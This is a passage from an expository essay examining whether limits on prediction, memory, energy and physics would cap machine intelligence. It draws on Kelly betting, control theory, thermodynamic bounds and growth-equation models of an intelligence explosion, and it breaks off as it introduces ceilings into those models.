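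Changing the scale removes the ceiling only if perfect prediction is possible. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best strategy is to always guess heads, which gives an average of 3.3 tosses per mistake, and no amount of intelligence can raise that number. Ord's example is a good objection to inferring a ceiling from a bounded score, but it doesn't apply to a ceiling created by irreducible uncertainty.

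### Checkers and mathematics

Some games without chance or hidden information have a ceiling that players can reach. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A program that never makes a losing move therefore cannot improve its results against a perfect opponent.

A player that has solved a game might still do better against weaker opponents. In tic-tac-toe, opening in the centre and opening in a corner both guarantee at least a draw. Against perfect play, four of the opponent's eight possible replies lose after a centre opening, and seven lose after a corner opening. Solving the game doesn't show which opening is more likely to win against a particular opponent, because that depends on how the opponent will reply.

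As in checkers, the answers in mathematics are fixed and the obstacle is computation, but mathematicians can't run out of problems. No formula can take any theorem and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. If one could, a program could find out whether any statement was provable by checking every proof up to that length, and logicians have shown that no program can do this in general. However many proofs a system can check, some theorems have proofs too long for it to find, and a system with more computing power or better methods could prove some of those.

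Progress in mathematics doesn't have to level off just because the weather or the stock market is unpredictable. Genewein and colleagues mention two recent results from OpenAI: a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The work didn't require forecasting any outside event.

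### Unlimited gains from a 60% coin

When outcomes are random, each forecast has a limit that no change of scale removes. But an agent can make many forecasts, and the gains from them can accumulate. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, calculated how fast a gambler's wealth can grow.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bookmaker offers even odds, so a winning bet doubles the stake. Kelly's rule is to maximise the average logarithm of wealth. A gambler who believes that the chance of heads is q, and that q is at least 50%, should stake a share 2q − 1 of their wealth on heads. Heads then multiplies the wealth by 2q, and tails multiplies it by 2(1 − q). Measured in doublings, the average growth per bet is

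$$0.6\,\log_2(2q) + 0.4\,\log_2\big(2(1-q)\big) \;=\; 1 - \text{log loss}$$

The log loss is the one from the coin forecasts earlier, so a better forecast directly means faster growth.

| Believed chance of heads | Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet (bits) | Value of $1 after 1,000 bets with 600 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | $1 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.022 | $3.4 million |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | $555 million |
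| 65% | 30% | 0.021 | $2.5 million |
| 75% | 50% | −0.049 | Almost nothing |

Even a perfect forecaster can gain only 0.029 bits per bet, because the entropy of the coin is 0.971 bits. But over 1,000 bets, the gambler's money typically doubles 29 times. Results vary widely with luck. About two thirds of gamblers who stake 20% of their money on each bet end up with between $1 million and $300 billion for each initial dollar, and fewer than one in a thousand lose money.

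*Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling* (2015) reports Kelly's observation that the best growth rate equals the capacity of a noisy communication line. For this coin, that is the highest rate at which one can reliably send information over a line that flips 40% of the bits. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (2008) proves more generally that, in horse races with given odds, the best growth rate and the entropy rate add up to a constant. More unpredictable races therefore slow the growth of wealth, but wealth has no maximum as long as some growth remains.

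The table also shows why the last small improvements in a forecast can matter. A gambler who believes 55% has an excess loss of only 0.007 bits per toss, which is all that a better forecast could remove. But the loss compounds with every bet. After 1,000 bets he has about 160 times less wealth than if he knew the true odds, and after 10,000 bets he would have more than 10²² times less.

Better observations also speed up the growth. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) describes Kelly's result that private information raises the best growth rate by exactly the mutual information between it and the outcome. For example, if a gambler could use the high-speed camera before betting on the 70% coin, the best growth rate at even odds would rise from 0.119 to 0.360 bits per bet.

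These gains depend on reinvesting. *Adversarial Thermodynamics* (2025) contrasts Kelly's gambler with a heat engine, whose outputs of work add up rather than compound. Similarly, someone who bets a fixed $1 on each toss of the 60% coin gains only about $200 over 1,000 tosses. These winnings also grow without limit, but much more slowly.

They also depend on a bookmaker who keeps offering the same odds. A bookmaker who learned that the chance of heads was 60% would change the odds, and even a perfect forecaster's wealth would then stop growing. If the odds are fair by the bookmaker's own probabilities, the gambler's wealth grows at a rate equal to the bookmaker's excess loss minus the gambler's. The entropy of the coin cancels out of this difference, so a gambler profits by forecasting better than the bookmaker, however random the event is.

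A defender of premise 3 can answer that the gambler is no more intelligent after the thousandth bet than before the first. This is true if intelligence means the quality of each decision. But a limit on the quality of each decision doesn't set a limit on wealth, or on anything else an agent can build up over many decisions. The premise therefore supports a much weaker conclusion about how much a machine could achieve than about how well it could choose.

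### How an agent can manage with less prediction

An agent can also change its situation so that unpredictability harms it less. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay observed that people forecast the weather but also develop ways of handling whatever weather comes. Another suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

A small calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, getting wet causes 10 units of inconvenience, and carrying an umbrella causes 1. Without a forecast, it is best to carry the umbrella every day, which causes 1 unit per day. With a perfect forecast, the umbrella is needed only on rainy days and the average falls to 0.3, so the forecast saves 0.7 units per day. If someone invents a light raincoat that causes only 0.1 units of inconvenience to carry, the same forecast saves only 0.07.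 The weather is as unpredictable as before, but being unable to predict it causes 90% less inconvenience. The inventor had to predict how the raincoat would behave, which is far easier than predicting rain.

Trial and error also reduces the need for prediction. A system that tests its changes to a program, as AlphaEvolve does, doesn't have to predict which ones will help.

Feedback is a third method. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting when someone will open a window, because it measures the temperature and reacts. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on such regulation in the 1950s, which he called the law of requisite variety. In terms of entropy, it states that

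$$H(\text{outcome}) \;\ge\; H(\text{disturbance}) - H(\text{response})$$

The law applies when different disturbances would lead to different outcomes under the same response. Suppose a machine faces eight equally likely disturbances, which is 3 bits of entropy, and its controller has only two responses, which is 1 bit. At least 2 bits of variation then remain in the outcome. To hold the outcome constant, the controller needs eight responses and enough information to choose the right one for each disturbance.

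Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much that knowledge can achieve. They compared a controller that observes the system with one that acts blindly, and proved that

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the reduction in the system's entropy that a controller can achieve with observations. The first term on the right is the largest reduction that any action can achieve without observations, and the second is the information that the controller C gathers about the system's state X. Each bit of observation can therefore remove at most one more bit of uncertainty.

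For example, a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller designed to turn it off can flip it or leave it alone. If the controller acts blindly, the switch remains equally likely to be on or off. If a sensor reports the state correctly 90% of the time, it supplies 0.531 bits of information. A controller that follows the sensor leaves the switch off 90% of the time, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.469. This reduction of 0.531 bits is the most the sensor's information allows. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, calls a controller optimal if it uses all its information in this way. A more intelligent controller with the same sensor and the same two actions could not reduce the entropy further.

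But an intelligent agent can also redesign the system. A button that turned the switch off whatever its state would let the controller remove the whole bit of uncertainty without a sensor. Similarly, a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and rails keep a train on its route without anyone forecasting the sideways forces on its wheels. The lost uncertainty passes into the surroundings, usually as heat.

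### Controlling a chaotic system

Touchette and Lloyd also applied their bound to chaotic systems. If the distance between nearby states grows by a factor of $2^\lambda$ at every step, a controller must gather at least λ bits per step to keep the system close to a target.

In the pinball game, errors grow at least fivefold per bounce, so a controller would need at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce. To keep the ball within 1 millimetre of a chosen path, it would have to measure the ball's position to within 0.2 millimetres and correct its course at every bounce. Predicting 12 bounces ahead with the same accuracy would require knowing the starting position to within 4 × 10⁻¹² metres, a small fraction of the width of an atom. With sensors accurate enough to predict only one bounce ahead, the controller could keep the ball on course for 1,000 bounces.

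*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends this approach to chaotic systems with many variables. It applies the theory to turbulent flow along a wall, where sensors detect the fluid's motion and the wall counteracts it to reduce drag. The controller reacts to the turbulence as it arises and doesn't need to forecast it far ahead.

A tiny push to a chaotic system has large effects later, so one of Heninger and Johnson's readers argued that chaos makes systems easier to steer. But measurement errors grow just as fast, so an agent can't foresee the effect of a push smaller than its uncertainty about the system's state. A controller that keeps measuring and correcting needs to predict only as far as its next correction, so it can control a system for longer than it can predict it. Another reader concluded that no agent can do this, but that is true only of a single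 push.

Feedback therefore works only if the agent can act on the system often enough. If the pinball controller could correct the ball only at every third bounce, it would have to measure the ball's position to within 0.008 millimetres instead of 0.2. People can't yet correct the path of a storm, so they have to rely on forecasts and storm-resistant buildings.

Opponents can use feedback too. One reader pointed out that an agent might arrange a large disturbance, but much less intelligent opponents can compensate for it if they observe its effects sooner and react faster.

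Some mistakes also can't be corrected. A player who says yes to the thirteenth banknote can't learn from the result. In these cases, an agent has to predict the outcome well enough or find a plan that is safe whatever happens, and such a plan doesn't always exist.

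## What do finite memory and finite energy add?

The entropy rate is the lowest average loss a predictor can reach if it remembers everything it has seen. Real predictors have limited memory, which can leave their loss far above the entropy rate however well they reason. They also need energy to run.

### A predictable sequence that needs a large memory

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin a million times, writes the results as 0s and 1s, and repeats this block forever. The sequence's entropy rate is zero, because a predictor that stores the whole block predicts every symbol after the first million correctly.

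Now suppose the predictor has only 100,000 bits of memory. It can store a tenth of the block and predict that tenth perfectly. For each of the other 900,000 symbols it can only say 50%, which costs 1 bit. Its average loss is therefore 0.9 bits per symbol. (It also needs about 20 bits to keep track of its place in the block, which barely changes the result.)

Using the same memory more cleverly would not help. At the start of each repetition, the memory holds at most 100,000 bits of information about a block that contains a million, so the predictor's loss over the repetition is at least 900,000 bits. The loss falls in proportion to the memory added. With 500,000 bits of memory it is 0.5 bits per symbol, and with a million it is almost zero.

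A predictor can also store the wrong information. One that always keeps the latest 100,000 symbols loses the full 1 bit per symbol, because the only useful past symbol appeared a million steps ago. A language model that reads only a fixed length of recent text has the same weakness, unless training has stored the block in its parameters.

Reasoning can reduce the memory needed if the block has a short description, as the output of a pseudo-random generator does. But almost no block of real coin tosses has a description much shorter than itself.

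### How much memory does a process demand?

Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, show that patterns a predictor misses look like randomness to it. Let $h(L)$ be the average uncertainty about a symbol for someone who has seen only the $L-1$ symbols before it. As $L$ grows, $h(L)$ falls towards the entropy rate $h$. The excess entropy adds up all the differences:

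$$E = \sum_{L=1}^{\infty} \left[h(L) - h\right]$$

For the repeating block, $h(L)$ is 1 bit for the first million values of $L$ and zero after that, so E is a million bits. E also equals the mutual information between the past and the future. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) calls it "the cost of amnesia". A predictor with the rules of the process but no memory of its past output would incur E bits of extra loss in total while it caught up.

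*Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices* (2016) describes this quantity as the least memory that could support the predictions. A perfect predictor sometimes needs more memory than that. If all pasts that lead to the same probabilities for the future are grouped together, the predictor only has to remember which group the actual past belongs to. The memory it needs is the entropy of the groups, which is called the statistical complexity of the process.

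| Process | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Excess entropy (bits) | Statistical complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that lands heads 70% of the time | 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin that repeats its last result 90% of the time | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Repeating block of a million random bits | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two measures differ for the second coin. A perfect predictor has to store the last toss, which takes 1 bit, but that bit provides only 0.531 bits of information about the next toss.

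*Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) measures how much an agent loses by forgetting with a "predictive gap", the information about the current observation that was in the agent's past but is not in its memory. For the predictor that stores a tenth of the block, the gap is 0.9 bits per symbol. Even an agent that reasons perfectly has this part of the excess loss until it gets more memory.

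Some processes require infinite memory, and Crutchfield and Feldman note that the sum for E is infinite in many cases of interest. Language may be one of them. If the pattern that Lufkin and colleagues found continued forever, with each doubling of the context reducing loss by about 80% as much as the previous doubling, the excess entropy of text would be infinite. Any finite memory would then leave some excess loss, but a larger memory would always reduce it.

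### The energy needed to erase a bit

A system that runs out of memory has to erase something before it can store anything new. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive this minimum from a single gas molecule in a box. The molecule represents 1 if it is in the upper half and 0 if it is in the lower half. To erase the bit, a piston pushes the molecule into the upper half, wherever it was before. If the box stays at a temperature T, compressing the gas from volume V to V/2 takes the work

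$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT\ln 2$$

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which leaves the box as heat. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, therefore allows about 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures per second. Refrigerating the computer would not raise this number, because the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the colder computer saved.

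The minimum applies only to operations that lose information. Seth Lloyd of MIT recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must use this much energy. Landauer showed that this was wrong. Turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 loses no information, so in principle it can use almost no energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps, which lose no information. A computer that worked this way would have to run slowly to waste little energy, and it would need extra memory for its intermediate results.

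Present hardware uses far more energy than Landauer's minimum. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) assume about 2.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per joule to estimate the energy used to train two language models. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the hardware would use about 1.4 million times the minimum.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to derive a limit on self-improvement from a data centre's power supply. They estimate how much of the power reaches the processors, divide it by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit, and multiply the result by the largest gain in capability that one erased bit can produce. Nobody knows how large that gain is, and a system that found better algorithms would increase it. Even if it were fixed, limited power would rule out singular growth only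 if improvement didn't feed back on itself too strongly.

### Why useless memory wastes energy

Prediction and energy use are also connected directly. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider a device whose state responds to a changing signal. The state contains some information about the current signal, $I_{mem}$, and some about the next signal, $I_{pred}$. The researchers prove that when the signal changes, the device wastes on average

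$$W_{diss} = kT \ln 2\,\left(I_{mem} - I_{pred}\right)$$

with both amounts of information in bits. They call the difference "nostalgia", since it is memory of the past that says nothing about what comes next.

For example, suppose a device records each toss of the coin that repeats its last result 90% of the time. The device stores 1 bit, but only 0.531 bits help to predict the next toss. The other 0.469 bits waste about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per toss at room temperature. If the coin were fair, the whole bit would be useless for prediction and would waste the full 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The waste occurs when the signal moves on from the value the device recorded, so a computer doesn't waste this energy again every second it keeps an old file.

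The device can also waste energy as it settles after each change. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the total, and a device with memory can approach Landauer's minimum only if it stores nothing useless. *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) found that nostalgia accounts for all the waste if the environment drives the device very slowly. *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models* (2019) describes similar waste in machines that generate patterns, which occurs when they discard information about a pattern's past that never affected its future.

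Still and colleagues assume that the device stays in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature and that it has no effect on the signal. An agent that acts on its environment violates the second assumption. Their result means that, among devices with the same amount of memory, better predictors can run on less energy, but it sets no maximum on how well a device can predict. The energy saving matters for molecular machines in living cells, some of which work at nearly perfect efficiency. In a computer that uses a million times Landauer's minimum, the saving is negligible next to other losses.

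### How good should a decision be if thinking has a cost?

An antelope that compared every escape route before running would probably be eaten first. Ortega and Braun use this example to explain why the best decision for an agent with limited resources is often not the one with the best outcome. In their model, an agent starts with a habit, $p_0(x)$, which is the probability that it would choose action x without thinking. Thinking changes these probabilities to $p(x)$. The agent maximises

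$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The first term is the expected value of the choice. The second is the cost of thinking, which grows as the agent moves further from its habit. A large β means that thinking is cheap. Physicists use a formula of the same form for free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work, so Ortega and Braun describe a decision-maker as a thermodynamic machine. The best solution is

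$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$$

Suppose the agent has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and chooses each half the time by habit.

| β | Chance of choosing the better action | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 |
| Infinite | 100% | 1 |

An agent for which thinking is expensive should accept some avoidable mistakes. If its computers become cheaper, β rises and its choices improve. The model therefore gives a maximum decision quality for each cost of thinking, and this maximum approaches perfection as the cost falls.

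The model can underestimate the energy needed to make a choice. Picking the best of 1,000 equally likely options takes 10 bits, which at Landauer's minimum would take about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, but the agent may have to examine all 1,000 options to find the best one. Ortega and Braun allow for this partly by letting the energy per bit vary. Moving a door or a train to one of two positions fixes one bit, just as moving a molecule does, but takes far more energy.

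### What could a kilogram of matter compute?

Lloyd calculated the limits for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one state to another that is clearly different. The more energy the system has, the shorter this time is. With an average energy E, a computer can perform at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}\ \text{operations per second}$$

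where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's formula $E = mc^2$, so the laptop could perform up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors would not change the total, because each processor would have less energy and run more slowly.

The laptop's memory depends on how many different states its matter can be in. Lloyd's estimate is about 10³¹ bits. A more general limit, due to the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, depends only on the energy E and the radius R of the region that contains it. In the form that follows from *Computational capacity of the universe*, it is

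$$\text{bits} \;\le\; \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this gives 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, far more than Lloyd's estimate. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's limit, and a black hole of one kilogram would be so small that its limit is only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

| Limit | What it restricts | Value | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
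| Landauer | Erasures per joule | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | Surroundings at room temperature |
| Lloyd, speed | Operations per second in one kilogram | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | All the mass serves as energy for computing |
| Lloyd, memory | Bits in one kilogram and one litre | About 10³¹ | Complete control over the state of the matter |
| Bekenstein | Bits in the same space | 1.6 × 10⁴² | None about the kind of matter |

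Lloyd stresses that computers may never reach these limits. At its maximum memory, the laptop would be at roughly a billion degrees, and its designers would have to control every particle and shield the laptop from all outside disturbance. In a normal laptop, almost all the energy is locked up in the mass of its particles, and billions of electrons represent a single bit.

A 1,000-watt chip with the efficiency that Takahashi and Hayashi assume performs 2.5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. Even if each one counts as 1,000 logical operations, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be about 10³³ times faster.

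### How much can a system learn per joule?

Takahashi and Hayashi derive a limit on how much information about the world's structure a system can acquire for each joule it uses. For a system that works in repeated cycles and reuses its memory, the maximum is 1/(kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature.

The limit disappears if someone supplies the system with blank memory. The system can then copy n bits of information into n blank bits by reversible steps, which in principle produce almost no heat if they are slow enough. But preparing the blank memory takes energy, and a fair calculation has to include it, just as it would include the energy used to charge a battery.

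The paper also works through an example with two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model needs about 0.45 fewer bits per token on a standard test, which saves 450 million bits over a billion tokens. It took about 4.4 billion more joules to train, so the result is 0.1 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the maximum. But this number depends on the choice of a billion tokens. With a trillion tokens, the same models would give 100 bits per joule. The ratio can help to compare training methods on the same test, but it doesn't measure how much more a system could learn.

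Takahashi and Hayashi themselves attribute the diminishing returns in AI training to algorithms and engineering, so diminishing returns today are not a sign that AI is approaching a thermodynamic limit.

### Would waste heat stop the growth first?

Almost all the energy that computers use ends up as heat, and the Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate how long waste heat from growing energy use would take to raise the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Starting from the world's total energy use of 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), it would take about 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year, and 1,000 years if it grew by 1% a year.

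Serious effects would come much earlier. Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would warm the surface by about 0.7 degrees, not counting climate feedbacks. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, 15% growth would produce that much waste heat in about 27 years.

But the 15% growth rate comes from AI's electricity use, which was only 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024, or about 1.7 exajoules. If AI's use alone kept growing at that rate, it would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in just under 70 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also hold the growth rate constant, though they mention that energy prices, more efficient hardware or a shortage of training data could slow it. Their calculation shows how quickly steady exponential growth uses up a large reserve, without establishing that AI will grow this way.

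Leaving the Earth would postpone the limit without removing it. If energy demand grew 15% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 200 years. About 35 years later, a civilisation would have to expand faster than light to reach enough new stars.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, go further and predict that thermodynamics, not data or money, will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. They give no figure for how much waste heat the planet can tolerate, and the thresholds in their model are only illustrations. Human energy use now heats the Earth about one six-thousandth as much as the Sun does. Zhu and Zhu also treat solar and wind power as safe because they only redirect energy already reaching the Earth. This is mostly right, although dark solar panels absorb some sunlight that the ground would have reflected.

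Zhu and Zhu argue that AI could reduce total energy use at first, such as by planning better routes for cargo ships. They expect that AI's own energy demand could later exceed these savings. They consider moving data centres into space, but in a vacuum the centres could lose heat only by radiating it. A one-gigawatt data centre would need a room-temperature radiator of about one square kilometre, even if both sides of the radiator faced empty space.

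### Are the physical limits too far away to matter?

In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh argued that a singularity may never come, partly because the universe imposes fundamental limits. Yampolskiy, who had earlier listed many of these limits, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that they certainly exist but may be too far away to reach in practice, in which case machine intelligence could still appear to explode. He adds that physical constants might change faster than intelligence improves, but he cites no evidence for this, and his main reply doesn't depend on it.

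The figures for energy support Yampolskiy's main reply. Earth could run about 1.2 million gigawatts of computing while keeping waste heat below 1% of absorbed sunlight. If hardware also became 1.4 million times more efficient, total computing power would be more than a trillion times that of a one-gigawatt data centre today. That would easily leave room for an explosion in Good's sense if intelligence kept improving with computing power.

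However, a trillionfold increase is only about 40 doublings. If computing power doubled every year, it would reach this limit in about 40 years, and a real explosion would get there sooner. The physical limits would hardly affect an explosion early on, but they could end it within a human lifetime.

More computing also helps much less with some problems than with others. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations. This is about 2⁴⁰⁰, so even a computer as large as the universe could not be sure of finding a 400-bit program by trying every possibility. A trillion times more computing power would let such a search handle programs only 40 bits longer. Programmers routinely write much longer programs because they don't search blindly, and a machine would also need better methods to make good use of extra power.

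## What shape would the growth of a limited system take?

A limited system could approach its limit slowly over centuries or get most of the way there in a week, depending on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Growth equations can describe this relationship.

### From doubling times to a growth equation

In Solomonoff's toy model, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, starting from two years. After n doublings, the speed A is 2ⁿ times the original and t = 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years have passed. Combining the two gives

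$$A = \frac{1}{1 - t/4} \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{A^2}{4}$$

Speed, A, grows at a rate proportional to A². One factor of A appears because each improvement adds a percentage of the present speed, and the other because the researchers run A times as fast.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a more general formula, which Benthall writes as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

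I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it (Bostrom's "optimisation power"), and R is its recalcitrance. If the system works on itself, O rises with I. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant.

Benthall points out that recalcitrance may rise too, because a system would make the easy discoveries first. If O and R both rise linearly with I, their ratio approaches a constant and growth becomes linear, which Benthall concludes would rule out an explosion. But linear growth has no ceiling, and it can be fast if the constant is large. The conclusion also depends on the scale used to measure I. If I is the logarithm of computing power, linear growth in I means exponential growth in computing power.

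All three models are cases of a power law:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Growth is slower than exponential if r is below 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and singular if r is above 1. The table shows how long a system with k = 1 that starts at A = 1 takes to reach two levels.

| r | Model | Growth | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Benthall, rising recalcitrance | Linear | 999 | 999,999 |
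| ½ | None of the three | Quadratic | 61 | 1,998 |
| 1 | Bostrom, constant recalcitrance | Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 2 | Solomonoff | Singular | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

None of these curves levels off. Ord notes that diminishing returns alone can't stop the growth in such models, and calls this a by-product of the power law. A power-law model therefore can't be used to test whether there is a ceiling, because the formula rules one out. For a model to have a ceiling, recalcitrance has to become infinite at some finite level.

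### Will automated research speed up or slow down?

Several recent models of AI research, including work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, draw on semi-endogenous growth theory. The economist Charles Jones introduced this theory in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Ord gives its central equation as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, progress is slower than exponential.

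AI researchers change this, because better technology also increases their number. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the available computing power. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, and substituting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If computing power stays fixed, this is the power law with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is larger than β, that is, if extra labour speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

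The same condition can be stated more practically in terms of research labour. If labour keeps doubling, efficiency eventually doubles λ/β times for each doubling, and progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites an estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It puts the chance that software progress would accelerate at about 50%.

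Outcomes differ greatly across that range. The table is based on the assumptions that λ is 0.6, computing power stays fixed and the first doubling takes three months.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of labour | r | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | About 150 years |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 22 months |
| 3.6 | 1.43 | 11 months |

Even in the singular cases, the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, which Ord calls an efficiency explosion or labour explosion. Ord suggests that the model may still give a lower bound, since these researchers could also work on increasing intelligence.

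### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law model, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by some date. Ord shows that this isn't true in general. Suppose that capability grows at a rate f(A), which can be any positive function of A. Climbing from A to A + dA takes the time dA/f(A), so the whole climb to infinity takes

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

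If A grows at rate f(A), its growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time, when the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting value of A to infinity is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A², starting at A = 1, the integral is 1. For f(A) = A, it is infinite, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

The case f(A) = A log A, with natural logarithms, lies between these. Its integral is also infinite, but growth is doubly exponential. A system that starts at 10 reaches 100 after 0.69 units of time, 10,000 after 1.39 and 100 million after 2.08, so the exponent doubles at regular intervals. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit a little from each other's work. Kurzweil preferred this equation because it avoids a literal singularity.

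In this family of equations, growth that is faster than exponential but not singular is a narrow special case. It becomes the normal case once a model includes the time each cycle of the loop takes.

### Why the length of the loop matters

Differential equations assume that every gain feeds back at once. In reality, a better AI has to finish some piece of research, and perhaps train a successor, before the gain can compound. Ord therefore also uses equations that proceed in steps:

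$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

With f(A) = A² and one step per year, a system that starts at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. The differential equation with the same f reaches infinity after one year. No choice of f can make the stepwise system infinite by a given date, because it adds a finite amount in each of a finite number of steps.

Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many steps in a finite time. Ord calls the duration of the nth step its generation time, Tₙ, and the gain from it ΔAₙ, and proves that

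$$A \text{ is singular} \iff \sum_n T_n < \infty \;\text{ and }\; \sum_n \Delta A_n = \infty$$

Ord calls the requirement on the times the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many parts. The requirement on the gains is the boundlessness condition, and meeting one condition does not compensate for failing the other.

Two of Ord's examples show that non-singular growth can far outpace singular growth at any time that matters in practice. In the first, the nth step takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. These times add up to infinity, so the growth isn't singular. But if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four steps, which take about two units of time. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, and A reaches infinity after about 101 units of time, but halfway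 to that date it has gained only about 69.

The computer scientist Hans Moravec had earlier found a similar threshold for Solomonoff's model. Even if the doubling times don't halve, the total time is finite as long as the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is finite. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... add up to infinity.

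Generation time differs from doubling time, which also depends on how much each step achieves. In the case with r = 1.1, the 40th doubling takes about six days, but Forethought estimates that training a leading AI takes about three months. The equation reaches infinity about three months after the 40th doubling begins, so if training still took that long, no finite improvement in the next AI could match the equation's growth.

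Other loops are slower or achieve less. According to Forethought, it takes many months to bring a new chip design into production and years to build a chip factory. Developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's finest chips can take decades, according to Ord. A system can rewrite its scaffold, the program that organises a model's work, within seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero, so truly singular growth is unlikely too.

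### How a ceiling changes the curve

Unlike a minimum generation time, which limits the speed of growth, a ceiling limits the level it can reach. The simplest way to add a ceiling K to an equation is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − A/K), which falls to zero as A approaches K. With this factor, exponential growth becomes the S-shaped logistic curve. The last column of this table shows the result for the singular equation dA/dt = A², with K = 1,000.

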